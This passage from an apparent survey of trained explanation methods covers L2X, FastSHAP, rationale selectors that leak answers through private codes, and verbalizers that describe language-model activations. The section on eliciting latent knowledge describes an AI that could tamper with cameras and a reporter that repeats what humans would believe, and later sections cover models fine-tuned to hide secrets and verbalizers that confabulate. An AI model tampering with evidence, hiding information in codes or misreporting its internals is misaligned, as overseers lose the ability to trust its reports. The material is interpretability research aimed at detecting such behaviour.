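where $f_y(x)$ is the predictor's probability for class $y$, and $p(y\mid x_S)$ is the probability that class $y$ would have if one knew only the features in $S$. In other words, it picks the features from which one could best guess the predictor's output.

For most predictors, nobody can compute $p(y\mid x_S)$ directly, so L2X trains a second predictor to estimate it from the selected features alone. Each round of training has four steps:

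1. Take a batch of inputs, which need no labels, and record the predictor's class probabilities.
2. Run the selector, which scores every feature, and draw a selection at random, favouring high scores.
3. Set the other features to zero and run the second predictor on the result.
4. Adjust both networks to bring the second predictor's output closer to the predictor's.

Step 2 causes a difficulty, because a feature is either in or out, and gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly. L2X therefore uses soft selections during training. It turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, adds random noise $G_i$ to their logarithms, and computes the weights

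$$C_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

At a low temperature $\tau$ (Chen and colleagues used 0.1), most of the weight usually falls on one feature. L2X repeats the draw $k$ times and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any draw. After training, it drops the noise and returns the $k$ features with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a film-review classifier that was 90% accurate. When they blanked out everything except the ten words that L2X selected, the classifier gave its original answer for over 90% of reviews. People who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole text.

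People do slightly better with less text. The difference could be chance, but the objective gives a reason to expect it, because a feature raises the score only if it supports the predictor's output. If the predictor calls a mixed review positive, the best selection keeps the praise and drops the complaints, so the reader sees only what counted in favour of the prediction.

### FastSHAP: learning to output Shapley values

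FastSHAP trains a network to output an attribution for every feature. The obvious approach would be to compute Shapley values for many inputs and train the network to reproduce them, but computing them is the slow step that the network should replace. Jethani and colleagues instead turned KernelSHAP's weighted regression into a training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

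As before, $v(S)$ is the average output for class $y$ when only the features in $S$ are revealed. Each training step draws an input, a class and a subset $S$, sampling $S$ according to the Shapley weights. The network outputs an attribution $\phi_i$ for each feature, and training pushes the sum of the attributions for the features in $S$ towards $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, the change in output from revealing $S$. Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network, with enough data, would minimise the training loss by outputting Shapley values for every input, provided that its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline average.

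To make the attributions add up, FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the features. For the predictor that multiplies two fair coin flips, the attributions at the point $(1,1)$ should sum to 0.75. If a half-trained network outputs 0.30 and 0.35, the sum is 0.10 short, so the correction adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.35 and 0.40. Revealing either coin alone raises the average output by 0.25, so the squared errors are 0.0100 and 0.0225, and the loss is their mean, 0.01625. At the correct attributions of 0.375 each, the loss is 0.015625.

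The loss is lower at the right answer but not zero, because a sum cannot reproduce a product. The training loss alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the explainer is. Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy by running KernelSHAP to convergence on test inputs and comparing the results with the explainer's.

Training also requires $v(S)$ for many subsets. By default, FastSHAP first trains another network to reproduce the predictor's output from inputs with some features masked. At its optimum, this network gives the predictor's average output conditional on the revealed features. The resulting explanations therefore have the drawback of conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to property ownership even when the predictor uses only years as a client. FastSHAP can instead use the version of $v$ that treats features as independent.

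On three sets of tabular data, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 predictor evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations than that, sampling is more accurate than FastSHAP. The image results were mixed. Jethani and colleagues removed the regions each method ranked most important and measured how often a classifier still predicted the original class. On CIFAR-10, the average rate was 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same $v$, so the regions FastSHAP found mattered more to the classifier. When they kept only the top-ranked regions instead, KernelSHAP did better, at 0.86 against 0.78.

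A more recent design does train on the output of existing methods. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) run several attribution methods on each training input, discard near-duplicates, filter the rest using ten faithfulness metrics, and train a network to reproduce the remaining attributions. A second loss term rewards attributions that correlate with the effect of removing features from the input. They report the best overall score on the ten metrics across 12 tasks involving images, text and tables. However, the comparison favours their method because they used the same ten metrics to filter its training data.

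### Predicting from the selection alone

L2X and FastSHAP explain a predictor that already exists. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) instead makes selection part of the prediction. A selector picks words from a review, a predictor estimates the rating from those words alone, and people use that rating as the prediction.

Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if not. For a review $x$ with true rating $y$, and a second predictor $h$, the cost is

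$$\big(h(z\odot x)-y\big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|,$$

where $z\odot x$ is the review with the unselected words removed. The first term penalises wrong ratings and the second penalises long selections. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. Four consecutive words in the middle of a review cost two switches, while four scattered words cost eight.

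Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Lei and colleagues sample a few selections for each review, compute their costs, and estimate the gradient for the selector as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\big].$$

Training then makes high-loss selections less likely relative to low-loss ones. Some other systems, such as L2X, use soft selections. Others use deterministic approximations, according to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024).

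Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. They checked the selections on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence discussed. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that chose words by attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The selector had therefore mostly learned, from the ratings alone, to choose words from the sentences that people had marked as relevant.

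*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this design's guarantee "certification of exclusion", but the guarantee covers only the second predictor's direct input. Words that the selector leaves out can still affect the prediction by influencing which words the selector keeps.

### Training a predictor and a surrogate together

Joint training can also produce two complete models, a complex predictor $f$ and a readable surrogate $g$, which both receive the whole input. One such method, called co-hoc training, updates them together to reduce a loss of the form

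$$\mathcal{L}_f+\mathcal{L}_g+\lambda\,D(f,g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_g$ measure each model's errors against the correct answers, and $D$ measures how far apart their outputs are. A variant trains the surrogate first and then holds it fixed while the predictor learns.

Both versions can raise fidelity by changing the predictor. Suppose that a predictor trained alone would give an applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying, while a fixed surrogate gives 0.5. If $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $D$ were squared distances from these two values, the predictor would settle at

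$$\frac{0.9+0.5\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 0.7 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.6 for $\lambda=3$. The surrogate now fits better, but the applicant has received a different score. This may be a good bargain if the predictor's extra complexity was adding little accuracy. To find out, a builder needs to compare the jointly trained predictor with one trained alone, and not just report the pair's fidelity. High fidelity also leaves open whether the two models use the same features, as it does for a surrogate fitted afterwards.

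### When the choice of words gives away the answer

A selector that reads the whole input can classify it and then pass the answer to the second predictor through its choice of features, regardless of what those features mean.

Suppose that half of a site's hotel reviews are positive, and that a selector has learned to tell which. It shows the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one:

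| Review | Class | Word shown | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| We arrived on Friday and loved everything about it | Positive | We | First |
| We arrived on Friday and hated everything about it | Negative | it | Last |

The second predictor receives the word in its original position, with blanks elsewhere. It soon learns that a word at the start means positive and a word at the end means negative, and it scores 100% even though both reviews contain both words and neither describes the hotel.

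A user would probably notice that "We" is a strange reason to call a review positive. Other codes are harder to spot. If the selector showed a remark about the room for positive reviews and one about the breakfast for negative reviews, each explanation would look sensible.

The training objective encourages such codes because it rewards accuracy and penalises length. The selections in the table give perfect accuracy with one word each. If a review calls the room "nowhere near as clean as the photos suggested", a selection that conveyed the reviewer's opinion would need several words and so receive a larger penalty.

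Joint training teaches the second predictor the wrong probability. An explanation should depend on $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of a class given the selected words, but the second predictor learns the probability given those words and the fact that the selector chose them. In the example, a review that begins with "We" has a 50% chance of being positive, but a review for which the selector shows the first word has a 100% chance. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's interpretation in terms of information requires the second predictor to give $p(y\mid x_S)$. Joint training does not ensure that it does.

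Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the best jointly trained selector never picks more than one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each extra feature. That feature's position is enough to identify the class. When the class is uncertain, different selections can stand for different sets of class probabilities.

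They then produced the failure in practice on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. L2X classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy using a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that used the whole image.

A subtler version of the failure leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan and pass on only that scan. The second predictor can then infer from the type of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so the explanation omits troponin even though it matters for every patient.

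### Scoring selections with random masks

The usual ways of checking a selection have trouble with these codes. A new model trained on the selected features would learn the code too. A model trained only on complete inputs may give arbitrary output when run on the selection alone, because most of the features are missing.

Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on inputs from which a coin flip removes each feature:

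$$\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid r\odot x)\big],$$

where $r$ is the random mask and $q_\eta$ is the evaluator. Since the masks have nothing to do with the input, the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. At its optimum, it gives $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every subset. In the hotel example, it would have learned that reviews beginning with "We" are as often negative as positive, so the selector's score would fall from 100% to 50%.

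REAL-X uses the same idea in training. It trains the second predictor only on randomly masked inputs, and trains the selector to pick a small set of features from which this predictor gives the right class. The second predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two networks can't develop a code in which the choice of features signals the class. Jethani and colleagues found that finishing the second predictor's training before starting on the selector works about equally well.

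They compared REAL-X with L2X and with INVASE, a jointly trained method that penalises the number of features instead of fixing it. They also built a control, BASE-X, which optimises its selector in the same way as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. On MNIST, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy of its own second predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
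| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's selections scored little better than random guessing among ten digits. The 30-point gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful result because it isolates the effect of random masking.

A practical weakness of the evaluator is that its training includes almost no small selections. Random masks that keep each of 784 pixels with probability one half almost always keep between 350 and 434 of them. A one-pixel selection is far outside this range, so the score of 11.4% may partly reflect the evaluator's lack of training on such inputs. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since one pixel can't reliably identify a digit, but scores for other small selections could be too low. Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator against separate models trained for individual subsets and found similar results.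 Varying the share of features that the masks keep would train the evaluator on more small selections.

REAL-X also recovered the features that joint training left out. In three synthetic data sets, one feature determined which formula generated the class. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. On the first data set, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

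The last test used chest X-rays labelled as normal or as showing an enlarged heart. L2X's second predictor was right on 75.0% of them, but L2X's score under EVAL-X was 54.0%, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last at 3.57. Radiologists can't read a private code between two networks, so their judgement is useful evidence, although it doesn't establish what a particular predictor relied on. REAL-X can explain an existing predictor if both of its networks are trained on that predictor's outputs instead of the true labels.

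### When both networks settle on a poor selection

Joint training can also get stuck, a failure that researchers call interlocking. At the start, the selector picks words roughly at random, and the second predictor learns what it can from them. The selector then improves only by finding words that this predictor already predicts well from.

Imagine a selector for beer reviews that can show either the opening words or the sentence about smell. The accuracy depends on what the second predictor has learned to use:

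| | Second predictor trained on opening words | Second predictor trained on sentences about smell |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows opening words | 60% | 50% |
| Selector shows the sentence about smell | 50% | 90% |

If training starts in the top left, neither network can improve alone. A selector that switched to the sentence about smell would lose ten points, because the second predictor has not learned to use that sentence and can't learn to until the selector passes it on. The pair stays at 60%, although 90% is possible.

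The selector is unlikely to start with a good selection, because there are so many possible ones. A review of 145 words, about the average in Lei and colleagues' data, has $2^{145}$ possible selections, or more than $10^{43}$. *FR* (2022) argues that an untrained selector will mostly supply noise, which the second predictor then overfits. It proposes that both networks share an encoder, the part that turns words into vectors, so that what the second predictor learns about the text also helps the selector.

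Liu and colleagues examined how a selector can make uninformative inputs predictive. Suppose that every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of either is no help in predicting the rating. By chance, an early selector shows the full stop in 55 of 100 positive reviews and 45 of 100 negative ones, and the comma in the rest. A review whose full stop is shown now has a 55% probability of being positive. The second predictor learns this slight tendency, and training then pushes the selector to show full stops in positive reviews more often. The tendency grows until punctuation becomes a code for the rating, a correlation that the selector created and that was absent from the original data. Liu and colleagues show a real case, which they admit to having picked for effect, in which a full stop was the entire explanation for a positive rating of a beer's appearance.

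In their main demonstration, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping to predict the rating. A second predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. When they gave the same fragments to a classifier trained on full reviews, its accuracy was only about 58%. They take this as a sign that the fragments contained little real information.

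This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the second predictor may largely have memorised its training data. The full-text classifier was also trained on whole reviews, which would lower its score on fragments even if they were informative. The experiment does show that a second predictor can fit meaningless selections almost perfectly, so a builder who checks only the training accuracy will not notice the problem.

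Their fix, A2I, adds an attacker, a third network that picks fragments that make the second predictor give the wrong class. If the second predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker will pick full stops from negative reviews. Training then pushes the second predictor towards a 50–50 output on the attacker's fragments, so full stops can no longer signal a positive review. Merlin-Arthur training also uses a hostile selector, to prove bounds on what the selected features reveal about the class.

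The attacker might also pick a genuine compliment from a negative review, and training would then teach the second predictor to give real evidence less weight. Liu and colleagues answer that compliments appear at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the second predictor gets equal numbers of examples with targets of 1 and 0.5 and learns to predict their average, 0.75, so it still classifies the compliment as positive, but with less confidence.

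Without the repair, their attacker usually succeeded in reversing the second predictor's answer on beer reviews. With it, the success rate fell to around 50%, close to chance. They also compared the selections with words that people had highlighted, using the $F_1$ score. A sample of the results, where the percentage is the approximate share of text selected:

| Data | Standard pair | Standard pair with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
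|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma, 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer palate, 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel service, 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |

The shared encoder helped a lot for aroma but slightly hurt for palate. A2I improved both designs in every comparison. For hotel service, it raised the standard pair's score by 13.6 points while prediction accuracy slipped from 97.5% to 97.0%, so choosing by accuracy would have meant keeping the pair with the worse selections. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, which makes the gains of two or three points hard to distinguish from chance.

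## Training a language model to describe the predictor's activations

Surrogates and selectors explain a prediction by pointing to parts of the input. This is little help when the user wants to know something the predictor has computed along the way, such as whether a photograph is fake. A verbalizer receives the predictor's activations, so it could in principle report such things. But it is hard to train, because nobody has a list of activations with their correct descriptions.

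### The reporter problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and outputs the footage likely to follow. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

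Some plans could look good because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the footage correctly then, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator uses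 only the plan and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first two situations, both reporters score perfectly, so training does not favour the translator. If the set accidentally includes an example of the third kind, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the human mistake. More labels of the same kind do not help, since every label records what a person believed. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out that training would produce the simulator, and that the two reporters would differ exactly where people need the reporter most.

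### Verbalizers trained on questions with known answers

One response is to put a known fact into the predictor's activations and train the verbalizer to report it. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt did this in LatentQA (2024). They gave the predictor an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, recorded its activations during the conversation, and trained a language model to answer questions about them. Another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

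In one training example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and later asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas to discuss. The verbalizer is asked how the assistant engages the user, and the target answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. Some examples use activations from only the text after the instruction, so the verbalizer has to infer the instruction from its effect on the predictor's state.

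Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA conversations with two other kinds of data:

- yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true;
- passages of ordinary text, where the verbalizer receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and has to produce up to 20 tokens that come before or after them.

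The last kind needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply it. To feed an activation $v$ to the verbalizer, Karvonen and colleagues put a placeholder token in its prompt and add $v$ to the verbalizer's own activation $h$ at that position:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The added vector has the direction of the predictor's activation and the length of the verbalizer's own activation, so activations from different layers are added at a consistent size.

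The verbalizers were tested on predictors that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, the verbalizer scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The verbalizers had never received activations from a fine-tuned model in training, so what they learned carried over to models of a kind they had not seen. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a black-box method worked better. It starts a sentence with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

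Success on most other questions is hard to interpret, because a verbalizer might recover the input text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and points out that it can score as well as a verbalizer that reads the predictor's state. Text inversion is close to the human simulator, because the answer comes from the input text rather than from what the predictor has inferred.

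Karvonen and colleagues tried to exclude text inversion by fine-tuning predictors on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each predictor only a person's name and asked the verbalizer about, for example, that person's favourite food. Recovering the text would yield only the name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for a fully trained one, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The verbalizers therefore extracted some knowledge that was absent from the text, but usually failed. Some of the failures may be due to the predictors, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts became yes-or-no questions. The activations may therefore not have held the facts in a stable form.

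Supervised training can only cover facts that researchers can plant or look up. No labels exist for what a predictor represents in situations nobody understands, so the builder has to rely on the verbalizer generalising to them. The verbalizer gives little warning when it fails. Karvonen and colleagues report that their verbalizer often guesses wrong, and they do not train it to express uncertainty.

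The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar question-answering verbalizers and found that simply rewording the question raised or lowered their scores by about ten percentage points. One verbalizer fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks.

### Training by reconstruction

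Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, dispense with questions. They rely on the idea that a good description of an activation should let another model rebuild it. The method uses three copies of one language model:

1. The predictor stays frozen. It processes a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale $h$ to length one.
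2. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, cut off after the same layer, reads only the description and outputs an estimate $\hat h(z)$ of the activation.

Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z}\big[\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared reconstruction error as its reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

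The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor an error of 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

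A plain copy of the predictor has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many text fragments. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the fragment, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start.

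The reward does not require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The summaries and the penalty make the descriptions readable.

The summaries also bring back part of the reporter problem. Claude Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation, and is instructed to name what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating one model's guess about another. Reconstruction training corrects the guess only where doing so helps rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

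Squared error also weights a fact by how much it changes the activation, regardless of how much it matters to the user. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. In the vault example, if the camera tampering accounted for only a small part of the activation, a description could omit the tampering and still score well.

The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

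### Testing for a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, like the selector that signals a review's class through the position of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the descriptions' passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before passing the descriptions to the reconstructor. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order, but each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

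However, the content of a description can also carry a code. An invented king's name could help the reconstructor by pointing to the right dynasty, and it would help just as much if the description were translated into French. Another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that something like this may happen. When they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory claims, the FVE fell substantially. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so some of the lost information may have been in false ones. The researchers expected the fall, because the rewriting removes information, and do not count it as clear evidence of a code.

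They also checked whether the descriptions became more informative, on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores generally rose during training for all three Claude models studied, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### How often the descriptions are false

Informative descriptions can still contain many confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.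 The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

This is surprising, because another of their experiments suggests that training should reduce it. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, so the reward should favour true claims. The effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. Repetition was a better guide, since a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

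*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness, truth and writing quality separately. It uses one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and gives each only the information its task requires.

| Judge | What it receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The description and a question | How often it picks the right answer |
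| Source support | The description and the original text | The share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
| Writing | The description alone | The number of unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages |

They applied the judges to the four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models:

| Predictor | Accuracy on questions about the text | Accuracy at picking the true continuation from ten | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
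|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful because a wrong detail may convey the right topic. One source text gives a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would correctly infer that the text reveals somebody's real name.

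The utility scores also reflect details beyond a text's topic. Lek and colleagues tested pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when it had the right description and when it had the other text's description. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means twice as probable, the difference rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Most of the increase came from the other text's description becoming more misleading. This is partly because the judge starts at 50% without a description, so the right one can at most double the probability, while a wrong one can push it toward zero, a drop that has no limit on a logarithmic scale.

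The source-support figures also have limitations. "Unsupported" covers harmless embellishment as well as serious error, and the judge is itself a language model. More importantly, the judge skips claims about the predictor's hidden computation, because the source text can't confirm or refute them. An error rate above 75% on the checkable claims is a reason to doubt the claims nobody can check, but it doesn't measure how often those are wrong.

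Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training procedure on three open models to see how the problem develops. A confabulation index rose as the FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The index averages the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its value after the warm start. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to around 1.5, whereas the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%. The rise in the index therefore mainly reflects worsening prose. The modest rise in unsupported claims may not conflict with Anthropic's flat rate, since the two results come from different models and judges. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case.

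### Information that squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found that the reward fails to credit some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, up, left or down, as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ or $(0,-1)$. A verbalizer correctly describes it as "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities, so a good reward should favour it over an empty description.

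The squared-error reward does not. If the reconstructor must output a vector $u$ of length one, as Lek and colleagues assume, its lowest possible average error given a description $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb E\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $H$ is the activation and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that fit the description. With no description, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. With "horizontal", left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by including the word.

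The situation changes if the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Let the true activation be $(1,0)$, and let the noisy copy be $(0.55,\,0.5)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each coordinate. Without a description, the four directions have these probabilities:

| Direction | No description | "Horizontal" |
|---|---|---|
| Right (true) | 51% | 95% |
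| Up | 44% | 0% |
| Left | 2% | 5% |
| Down | 3% | 0% |

The best estimate is the average of the four vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Adding the description moves this estimate from about $(0.48,\,0.41)$ to about $(0.91,\,0)$ and reduces its squared error from 0.44 to 0.008, so the true but partial description now earns a reward.

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues built on this idea, adds up the errors over a range of noise levels. Write the noisy activation as $x_\lambda=a_\lambda x+b_\lambda\epsilon$, where $x$ is the activation after a fixed rescaling, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\lambda=\log(a_\lambda^2/b_\lambda^2)$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The reconstructor estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, and the verbalizer's reward is

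$$R(h,z)=-\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda.$$

Intermediate noise levels matter most, because the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description when there is almost no noise, and can only predict the average when there is almost nothing but noise. In the four-direction example, the description "horizontal" raises the average reward by about $\log 2\approx0.69$, the information gained by narrowing four equally likely directions to two.

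Lek and colleagues then trained verbalizers with each reward on the same three open models:

| Predictor | Reward | Accuracy on questions about the text | Score for predicting the model's behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
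| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The behaviour score measures how well the judge can tell from a description whether the predictor will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA lowered this score on two of the three models, but its descriptions otherwise kept most of their usefulness, made fewer false claims and were more clearly written.

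It is less certain that the new reward caused the improvement, because Flow-NLA also starts from a different reconstructor and scores descriptions with an average of the reconstructor's recent versions. Lek and colleagues caution against crediting the reward alone. The four-direction example shows that squared error fails to reward some true statements, but it does not explain why false ones (confabulations) arise or why training fails to remove them. Both the old and new rewards favour whatever helps to predict the activation.

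Even with Flow-NLA, between 61% and 73% of the checked claims lack support. These rates are close to or below those after the warm start, so most of the confabulation was present before reinforcement learning. A plausible cause is that the warm-start summaries name and quote details of the text. A verbalizer trained to imitate them would learn to supply a name or quotation even when the activation contains none. If so, changing the reward will only partly reduce confabulation, and builders could also try warm-start summaries that omit such details.

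### Identifying an activation without describing it

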